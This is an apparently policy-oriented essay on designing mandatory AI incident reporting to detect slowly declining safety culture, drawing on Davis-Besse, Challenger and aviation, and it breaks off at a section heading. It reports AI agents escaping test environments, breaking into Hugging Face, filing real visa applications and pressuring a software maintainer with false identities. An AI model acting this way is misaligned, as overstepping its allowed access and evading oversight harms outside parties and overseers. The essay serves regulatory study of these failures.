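# Designing mandatory incident reporting for AI developers to detect slow decline in safety culture

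## What incident reporting is and how safety culture declines

In incident reporting, organisations that run hazardous technology tell a regulator when something has gone wrong. Airlines and nuclear plants have done this for decades, and laws now require developers of the most capable AI models to report some safety incidents to governments. A report of one serious event lets the authorities limit the damage and warn others. An analyst who reads many reports together, most of them about minor incidents, may also notice that an organisation handles risk worse than it did two years ago.

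Raising an alarm and detecting slow decline require different reporting rules. For an alarm, a regulator wants a few fast reports of severe events and can close each file once the danger has passed. Slow decline shows mostly in less severe events, which hurt nobody and look trivial one at a time. If the rules exclude these events, the regulator cannot tell a healthy organisation from a deteriorating one that has not yet had an accident, because neither files any reports.

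An *incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the people running it, caused harm or breached a safety or security limit. The same definition applies to older industries, with a reactor or aircraft in place of the AI system. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident, but somebody stopped it or it ended harmlessly. An *event report* is triggered by a single event and is due within a fixed time of its discovery. A *periodic report* covers all reportable events in a period and is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything happened. An empty periodic report is still informative, because somebody has had to state that there was nothing to declare.

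*Safety culture* means the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it competes with other goals. *Safety Culture* (2002), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) survey by J. N. Sorensen, traces the term to the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 and found its root cause in the "human element". The group did not properly define the term until 1991, when it described safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants. It conceded that these qualities are mostly intangible and said the task was to find tangible signs of them. In 2002, Sorensen's survey concluded that identifying reliable indicators still needed work.

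Nuclear regulators tend to use "safety culture" to mean a standard that plants must meet, according to *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training text for inspectors. A neutral sense is more useful here, in which every organisation has a safety culture, whether strong or weak, and a strong one can weaken.

### How aviation and nuclear power collect reports

In American aviation, different bodies investigate accidents and collect reports of small events. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, independently of the industry and of its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and publishes its findings in full. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects anonymous, no-fault reports of small events, which analysts read for systemic problems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends both as models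 for AI. The reporting system is limited as a measure of decline because reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem does not show how often it occurs.

The US nuclear industry has several layers of reporting. Plants file event reports with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about particular failures. They also supply performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned power changes and the amount of coolant leakage, which NRC combines with its inspection results into colour ratings that run from green through white and yellow to red. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for the US Congress, found that each plant also writes several thousand internal problem reports a year, and that the NRC inspectors stationed there have time to follow up only some of them. To gain efficiency, NRC in 1999 closed the office that analysed operating experience across all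 plants and spread its work among other offices.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and gave a name to the process behind it. *Normalisation of deviance* is the process by which departures from a safety rule come to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from her work and later research:

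- **Production pressure** makes safety checks look like friction, until the person who wants to wait has to prove that there is a danger.
- **False assurance from past success** treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The inference is weak: a practice that fails once in a hundred trials has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first fifty.
- **Structural secrecy** is the loss of information through ordinary division of labour. One department sees a symptom, another would know what it means, and no reporting line joins them.
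- **Erosion of independent oversight** sets in when a regulator and an industry have worked together for so long that trust replaces checking.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail. NASA's managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had openly documented O-ring erosion on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve, and by the end the burden of proof had shifted to those who urged caution. Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because of foam shedding, which its managers had come to regard as a known and minor issue.

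In Vaughan's account, safety can decline without anyone acting in bad faith. She contrasted this with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the consequences of breaking a rule and decides to break it. Penalties for concealment can deter that manager, but they don't lead someone who sincerely regards a deviation as normal to report it, because that person isn't hiding anything and doesn't see the deviation as an incident.

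### Davis-Besse

In February 2002, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company shut down Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant it operated on Lake Erie in Ohio, to refuel it and check for cracks in the nozzles, the tubes through which the control rods pass into the reactor vessel. It found several cracks. As a repair machine drew back from one nozzle, the nozzle tipped sideways because the six and a half inches of steel that should have held it in place had gone. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) describes the cavity, discovered in early March, as 20 to 30 square inches in area and extending through the full thickness of the vessel's lid to a thin stainless-steel lining.

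The lining had been holding back the reactor's pressurised coolant, which it was not designed to do, and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and if the back-up systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. In a preliminary estimate in 2004, the NRC found that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months of operation.

*Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* classifies the case as a near miss discovered by chance. Under the definitions above, it was already an incident, because the plant's operating limits prohibited any leak through the pressure boundary. No event report revealed the breach, because the plant had attributed its signs to other leaks.

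The corrosion came from boric acid, which operators dissolve in the coolant to help control the reaction. NRC and the industry had known for decades that the acid could corrode carbon steel. They expected leaking coolant to flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals, although tests had shown that wet acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year. NRC's inspection team estimated that the damage took at least four years, and the plant showed signs of it throughout. The figures below come from GAO and the NRC task force.

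| Sign | Earlier level | Later level | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant leakage from unidentified sources (limit: 1 gallon a minute) | about 0.06 gallons a minute or less, 1995 to mid-1998 | up to 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | repaired a faulty valve, did not trace the rest |
| Boric acid on the containment air coolers | cleaning seldom necessary before 1998 | 28 cleanings, late 1998 to May 2001 | made cleaning a routine task |
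| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | typically one change a month | monitors out of action hundreds of times, 1998 to 2002 | moved the sampling points, installed air filters |
| Boric acid on the vessel lid | a light dusting in 1996, with larger deposits at some nozzles | "mountains" in 2000, much of it rust-coloured | removed part of it and restarted |

The third row is perhaps the clearest case of a deviation becoming normal. The radiation monitors were meant to detect coolant leaks. When their filters kept clogging, FirstEnergy asked NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown while monitors were out of service, and NRC agreed in November 1999. Cleaning the air coolers also became routine. As soon as staff finished one cleaning, the engineer in charge opened the paperwork for the next, and staff held other maintenance jobs for those visits. The restart schedule determined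 how much acid workers could clear from the lid. For over a decade, mainly because of cost, the company put off a modification that would have let workers inspect the lid properly.

FirstEnergy did formally report one event to NRC. In 1998 boric acid corroded the fasteners of a valve on the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. NRC issued a violation in 1999, and the company promised a better corrosion programme. NRC's inspectors judged the completed and planned actions adequate but never went back to check that the planned ones were carried out. The reporting system had worked as intended for that valve, but during the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff were astonished by the deposits on the reactor's lid and still restarted the reactor without removing them all.

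According to GAO, NRC's resident inspectors knew of all the signs of leakage but did not understand what they might mean together. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the lid in the spring of 2000 but did not tell his supervisor. The regional manager whose staff oversaw the lid inspection that year said he had been unaware of the leakage problems. The region's available staff went to other plants with worse reputations.

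Inspection reports from 1999 described the rust in the filters as a "distraction to plant personnel". In April 2000, NRC adopted its current oversight process, which let inspectors write up only issues of more than minor significance. Leakage below the limit did not qualify, so inspectors stopped reporting it. GAO found that Davis-Besse received only green ratings from that month until the corrosion was discovered. Coolant leakage was one of the performance indicators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, a commentary from an advocacy group, notes that on the same day in April 2002, NRC announced a top rating for the plant and reported that the corrosion had compromised safety margins more than any event since 1979.

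The NRC task force concluded that the event was preventable and gave three reasons why nobody had prevented it. NRC, the plant and the industry had failed to follow up relevant operating experience; the plant had not given safety issues enough attention; and NRC had failed to incorporate information it already held into its assessments. The task force also found that the plant habitually treated symptoms to protect production and had long accepted degraded equipment. NRC had the power to act, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* states that it would have required a shutdown had it known of the damage.

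Staff at the plant had partly stopped reporting as well. A company spokesman told the trade magazine EHS Today that employees were not afraid to raise problems but "felt the issues they raised were never addressed". Local critics disputed that employees were unafraid and spoke of intimidation. The same article reports a federal grand jury investigation into false statements allegedly made to the NRC in the autumn of 2001, so innocent drift may not fully explain what happened, at least in the final months.

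A rule that compared the plant's leakage with its own past levels would have flagged a problem. After the 1999 repair, unidentified leakage ran at three to five times its earlier average, and the task force listed the lack of any criterion based on that average as one reason for the inaction. The flag would not have identified the lid as a source, however. FirstEnergy later put the leak at the nozzle beside the cavity at about 0.025 gallons a minute, a small part of the rise, and the daily estimates were so noisy that some were negative. Finding the leak would still have required a proper inspection of the lid.

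GAO wanted NRC to develop a method for spotting early signs of deteriorating safety, since neither inspections nor indicators directly assessed safety culture. NRC refused, arguing that direct involvement in those aspects of a plant's operations would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that it meant analyzing data for changes in performance, and that operators would still manage the plants. NRC later changed its position, and its guidance on inspecting for safety culture dates to 2006, according to the agency's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

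### The argument that AI developers are prone to the same drift

In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues argued that the structure of organisations building advanced AI makes them prone to drift towards failure, however capable their systems become. Their examples include Challenger, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling anomalies with informal workarounds, without systematic reporting. At Boeing, employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw.

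The paper finds all four mechanisms in AI development. Commercial competition and rivalry between the United States and China create the production pressure. Companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety, although a system can do well on a test and still behave in worrying ways that the test was not designed to detect. As a sign of this danger, the paper cites the July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and several have resigned, saying that products came first. Developers define, run and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them, while the expertise to check their work accumulates inside the same companies. The paper's boldest claim is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because drift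 happens through those processes.

This is a persuasive description of how an organisation could go wrong, and it fits Davis-Besse well, a case the paper does not use. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies are going wrong. Barkett and colleagues say that they chose their cases for the quality of the records, and that the cases show how drift operates, not how often it ends in failure. But investigators compile records of that quality after catastrophes, so all three cases ended in catastrophe. The sample leaves out organisations that tolerated similar deviations without harm, or that noticed and corrected them, so nobody can say how much the four mechanisms raise the odds of disaster. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in five industries, but the review gathered studies that already applied the concept.

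The paper also contains no measurements from inside an AI company. Its claim that the burden of proof has reversed relies on models, books and policy papers about AI races. It acknowledges that it has no "smoking gun", and that resignations and revised safety policies are equally consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. It adds that an engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas a worrying anomaly in an AI system may be hard to tell from normal behaviour. It also says that AI developers are far more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were.

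They propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new safety information; if they are drifting, the changes should follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive. Outsiders can already run this test on published documents, but it covers what companies promise, not how they treat a small anomaly on an ordinary day. Throughout those years, Davis-Besse had a written procedure requiring staff to remove boric acid from the vessel lid, but the cleaning logs and filter changes showed the decline.

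## Choosing what developers must report

A reporting regime starts with a reporting threshold that sets which events a developer must report. A regulator can count only events above the threshold, and at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant the coolant leakage was below the threshold that applied there.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, railways and healthcare. They describe several ways to define which events must be reported. A rule can list types of event. It can also set a threshold based on the outcome (a death, for example), what the system did, or a breach of procedure. Existing AI laws rely mainly on outcomes, which works better for raising an alarm than for detecting slow decline.

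### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, pursuing long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had confined them to a closed environment without internet access and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were apparently looking for information that would help them in the test.

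Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible. Nobody was physically injured, and the financial damage was limited. This was an incident in the sense defined earlier, because the agents breached a security limit and harmed an outside company. It is much less clear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that question for the Institute for Law and AI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

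### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states oblige developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to report "critical safety incidents". The laws are California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which forms Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. It covers four kinds of event:

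- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Catastrophic here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
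- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

These definitions set a very high threshold for reporting. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

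Since nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, only the clause on deception could apply, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all its conditions. The agents did get around their restrictions and try to complete their developer's test with stolen information. But they may just have been using every available means, and public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure skill at set tasks in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. The condition on catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI capability raise that risk a little, and a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than 50 deaths.

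Officials in California reached the same result. They said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, which researches AI governance.

Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to establish whether its model deceived it, and whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it knows whether it must report. The report and the investigation that follows should help answer those questions.

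A further problem for a regulator who wants to detect slow decline is that the developer makes these judgements itself. A company that has grown used to odd behaviour in its agents will find fewer cases of "materially increased" risk, and it may do so in good faith. Its reports could become rarer as its safety culture gets worse. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public-records law.

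The reports also contain little information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the required contents under SB 53 as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. An analyst could count such reports but would have little basis for comparing them.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, in either case only if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York later replaced that wording with California's. The case for having to report the breach would have been much stronger under the earlier text, although lawyers could still have argued about the increase in risk.

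Under SB 53, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But these assessments cover what could go wrong, and a developer can write one without listing anything that has gone wrong.

### The European Union

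The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is still based on outcomes, but it is far lower than California's because serious injury to one person or serious damage to property is enough. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and its reporting rules also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks.

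OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, as GovAI notes. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The text of the Act suggests at least two ways a similar event could go unreported. If agents broke out of a test but stopped before they damaged anything, there would be no serious harm to report. The Act also doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The breach involved both an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol. If the unreleased model had acted alone, its developer could have argued that the event lay outside the Act.

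Under the Code of Practice, a developer that reports a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. This clause applies only when there has been a serious incident, so a regulator would receive the data only after the harm that the near misses might have foreshadowed.

### Federal proposals and guidance in the United States

The United States has no federal law aimed specifically at incidents at AI developers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), reviews the general laws that might apply instead. Public companies must disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test, without a cyberattack or data leak of this kind, may have no clear duty to disclose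 it.

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the House on 25 June 2026, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported. The Department of Commerce would decide which models the law covers and would work out the reporting thresholds with developers, academics and security officials. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* gives the list of reportable matters:

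- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself
- other risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats

None of these depends on harm, and the breach of Hugging Face would probably qualify as an attempt to evade oversight. But the list mixes two kinds of information. An escape or a theft may show that a company failed to keep control. The discovery that a new model is good at cyberattacks is important to the government, but it is not evidence of how carefully the company works. An analyst looking for decline would have to separate the two kinds before counting anything.

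Another House proposal, the "Great American AI Act", would require large developers to report critical safety incidents and would override state laws on the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If Congress adopted the states' definition of "critical safety incident", the gap that left out the Hugging Face breach would apply nationwide.

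The clearest definitions so far appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary document published on 16 October 2026 by the US federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, where those exist to limit the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is *uninstructed* if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

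Hoefer (2026) emphasises in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. He applies the definition to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. No state law's definition would cover this case. Under the federal definition, both this case and the breach of Hugging Face look like control incidents, without anyone having to argue about deception or catastrophic risk.

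The federal definition has its own gaps. The word "significant" still leaves the developer some discretion. The agencies also treat an action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it, for example through commands hidden in a web page. That distinction helps engineers, who need to know whether an agent went wrong by itself. It is less helpful for judging an organisation, because a company that leaves a known weakness open for months has been careless whether an intruder exploits it or an agent gets through it by accident. NIST may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for separate guidance on attacks against AI systems and on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

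| Rule | Status | Must there be harm? | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | state laws | yes, except for deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | below the threshold, according to California officials |
| EU AI Act | law | yes, though indirect harm and infringements of rights count | OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | no | probably reportable |
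| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | voluntary | no | control incident |

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The case for near misses and internal events

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably bring incidents to light. The public learned of the recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and the developers' own announcements. Its brief makes seven recommendations:

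1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable agent attribution, the identification of which AI system, and whose, carried out an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit the penalties for those who report.
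7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

One reason to set the reporting threshold low enough to include near misses is that they happen often enough for a regulator to notice a change in risk. If a developer goes from one harmful incident every two years to one a year, its risk has doubled, but no regulator could distinguish this from bad luck for a long time. A rise from 40 near misses a year to 80 is hard to overlook. It may have an innocent explanation, such as more activity or more diligent reporting, but someone would at least ask about it.

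People use "near miss" in two senses, however, so a law has to choose one. Wei and Heim count any event that could have caused harm but did not. The federal agencies count such an event only if the agent did not significantly breach its operator's controls. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. All ten runs were near misses by Wei and Heim's definition, but most would probably be control incidents by the federal one. A regulator who asked for "near misses" without defining them would get different counts from two companies with the same record.

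The broader sense of *incident*, which includes any breach of a safety or security limit, is better for detecting decline because it leaves chance out of the classification. Whether the maintainer of a software project is alert on a given day is unrelated to the quality of a developer's controls, so it should not determine whether the event is counted.

Near misses in the narrower sense are useful for a different reason. They can reveal a failure by people before any AI system has acted on it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, recounts this in connection with break-ins that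 reached outside companies. The internet access was unsafe from the first day, and a duty to report near misses would have covered it as soon as somebody noticed, even if no agent had ever used it.

A law that covers only released products would miss training, evaluation and internal use, where work is most experimental and the pressure to move quickly is probably strongest. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers are likely to be the earliest users of their own models, and that the models they use internally will often be more capable than the public ones and run with fewer safeguards. They expect this gap to grow as companies use AI in their own research.

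Internal events are harder to interpret. Evaluators try to provoke bad behaviour, so a company that tests harder will find more of it. The British test deliberately gave agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, so its 10 runs in 122 don't show how ordinary products behave. If developers had to report every alarming test result, they could improve their record by testing less. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments but set no minimum standard for them, since companies could then skip the assessments or do them badly.

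A workable rule is to require a report when an event crosses the boundary of the test. An agent that deceives its evaluators inside a test for deception has shown the behavior that the test was designed to detect. If it leaves the test environment, contacts a real person or disables the monitoring, a control that the developer relied on has failed. The federal definition comes close to this rule, since it refers to the limits that an operator sets for the task. Similarly, the American nuclear rule on event reports requires a plant to report when an emergency system starts up unexpectedly, but not when the start was part of a planned test.

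### Where the near-miss ratios come from

Advocates of near-miss reporting often quote a ratio of near misses to harmful events. Wei and Heim cite two very different figures from healthcare. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18 per cent caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, which is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

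The number 300 also appears in older work on workplace safety. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Later critics could not examine the files behind these figures. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, used accident reports from 297 companies and interviews with workers to estimate that there were 600 near misses for each serious injury.

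There is no reason to expect any of these ratios to hold for AI. Each depends on what the researchers counted as a near miss and what they counted as harm. The hospital's ratio rises from under five to over 80 if only major harm is counted. The hospital figures also cover only reported events, so they depend on reporting completeness, the share of reportable events that staff noticed and reported. If nurses become more willing to report small mistakes, the ratio rises even though the wards are as safe as before.

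The ratio of mishaps to serious harm also depends on the hazard. Falls from a ladder have been about equally dangerous for a century, so the share that ends in injury may be fairly stable. But the damage an AI agent can do depends on its abilities and the access people give it. Both can change with each new model, so a ratio measured in the spring could be badly wrong by the autumn. Rare disasters may also have different causes from common mishaps, in which case even an exact count of mishaps would not predict them.

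The AI record is also too selective to yield its own ratio. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. His wider tally was more than 80. Companies are presumably more likely to disclose cases that outsiders already know about, so the true share with outside effects is probably lower than half. Even so, his count suggests that a threshold based on outside effects would exclude many of the cases that developers thought worth announcing.

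So a regulator should not use a ratio to forecast the next disaster or to decide how many near misses a company should have. The case for collecting reports of harmless events depends only on the weaker claim that they outnumber harmful ones, which is well supported in other industries.

### The objection that regulators will drown in reports

Legal.io's *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* summarises two warnings from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Overly broad duties could burden developers and produce information of little value, and plaintiffs could use mandatory reports against the companies that file them. Wei and Heim also say that thresholds must not be so low that reports of doubtful use flood the system. The experience of the nuclear inspectors, who could follow up only some of their plants' internal problem reports, supports this concern.

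Aviation shows that large numbers of reports are manageable with enough staff to read them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received over two million reports since 1975, or about 40,000 a year on average. The known cases at AI developers number in the dozens. Near misses would add to that, perhaps by a great deal, and a developer running agents around the clock could generate an enormous number of automated alerts. A sensible rule would make an alert reportable only after a person, or a check that the regulator accepts, has confirmed that something went wrong.

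The usual reply to the objection is tiered reporting. Legal.io describes a proposed federal database, supported by the non-profit The Future Society, to which developers would have to report events involving deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. They could report operational failures and near misses voluntarily. This would keep the burden low and might teach engineers a lot. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal notification of a qualifying event from ongoing sharing of safety knowledge, which is where the voluntary tier belongs.

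Making reports of the most useful events voluntary is the wrong arrangement for detecting decline. The number of voluntary reports depends on people's willingness to write them, and a company whose safety culture is weakening is likely to become less willing. Whole companies may also stay out. American railways have a confidential system for reporting close calls, modelled on the one in aviation, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. They suspect that AI developers might be similarly reluctant, because the developers compete closely and have shared little about their models.

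A better tiered system would keep both tiers mandatory but vary the amount of detail required. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a law with light requirements can cover a wide range of events, while more onerous disclosures suit narrow categories. Severe incidents would need a full event report, while a minor breach or near miss would need only a few standard fields in a periodic report: what happened, which control failed, how somebody noticed and whether it had happened before. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and aggregate reports. Aggregation saves work, but it can remove the details an analyst needs to see that five small events had the same cause, so companies should report much more than a single total. Tiers do not address Thierer's concern about lawsuits.

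### Lists of reportable events

Whatever tiers are used, a threshold has to be clear enough that two honest people would classify the same event the same way. Wei and Heim give two examples of what happens when it isn't. When American rules left it unclear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same problem. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

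Nuclear and aviation regulators deal with this by listing concrete events. The American rule 10 CFR 50.73 sets out what a nuclear plant must report in writing. A plant must report many of these events even if they cause no harm and release no radiation. For example, it must report operating in a way that its technical specifications prohibit, or anything that could have prevented a safety system from doing its job. The report must also mention earlier similar events at the same plant, which helps anyone looking for a trend.

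EU Regulation 376/2014 does the same for civil aviation and combines a mandatory list with a voluntary channel. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others must report occurrences that may represent a significant risk to safety and that fall into set categories. A 2015 implementing regulation lists the specific events in each category. People may voluntarily report anything else they regard as a hazard. Regulators can then count the mandatory reports and use the voluntary ones to learn about hazards the list didn't anticipate.

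No AI law contains such a list yet. The following table shows how some of the existing items might translate.

| Reportable now | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Operation that the plant's technical specifications prohibit (nuclear) | Running a model without a safeguard that the safety policy requires |
| Unplanned start of an emergency system (nuclear) | Emergency stop of an agent outside a drill |
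| A condition that could have prevented a safety system from working (nuclear) | Monitoring out of action while agents were running |
| One cause that disables several independent safety systems (nuclear) | One fault that defeats two safeguards at once |
| Any rejected take-off (aviation) | A training run that staff halted for safety reasons |
| A large unintended departure from the assigned track (aviation) | An agent acting outside its assigned task |

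Several of these events are signs of caution. A pilot who rejects a take-off has usually made the right decision, but airlines report it anyway, because a rising number would point to a problem with the aircraft or the procedures. Developers should report halted training runs for the same reason. If a regulator counted each halt against the developer, staff would have a reason to let the run continue.

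The nuclear list relies on each plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence and which the operator cannot change without the regulator's approval. AI regulation has no equivalent; developers write their own safety policies and can revise them. If the law made every breach of a company's policy reportable, a company could reduce its reports by loosening its policy, and strict companies would look worse than lax ones. The regulator therefore needs to define a core list of events that every developer must report, such as an agent leaving its test environment or a monitoring outage. Developers could report breaches of their own policies in a separate count, along with any changes to those policies.

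Approved exceptions belong on the list as well. After the NRC relaxed the rule on Davis-Besse's radiation monitors, running with monitors out of service was less of a departure from the rules, but the leak remained. An AI developer could relax its rules without a regulator, by signing a waiver whenever a required check is inconvenient. Each waiver may be reasonable, but a growing number of them is the kind of change Vaughan described at NASA, and a list of only violations would leave it out.

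Regulators will also need to revise the list. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have narrow rulemaking authority for this, since the important types of event will change as people understand the technology better, and some will stop being worth reporting. However, each revision makes trends harder to detect, because counts under a new definition cannot be compared with earlier ones. Keeping the core events fixed for several years and adding new events as separate categories would reduce this problem.

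## Setting deadlines and reporting cycles

Once a regulator has chosen which events developers must report, it has to decide how soon they must report them. Three intervals separate an event from an official response. The *discovery interval* runs from the event until the developer notices it. The *reporting interval* runs from discovery until the developer tells the authorities. The *review interval* runs from when the report arrives until someone who can act on it has read and checked it.

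Legal deadlines mostly govern the reporting interval. In two well-documented cases from 2026, the discovery interval was much longer.

### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

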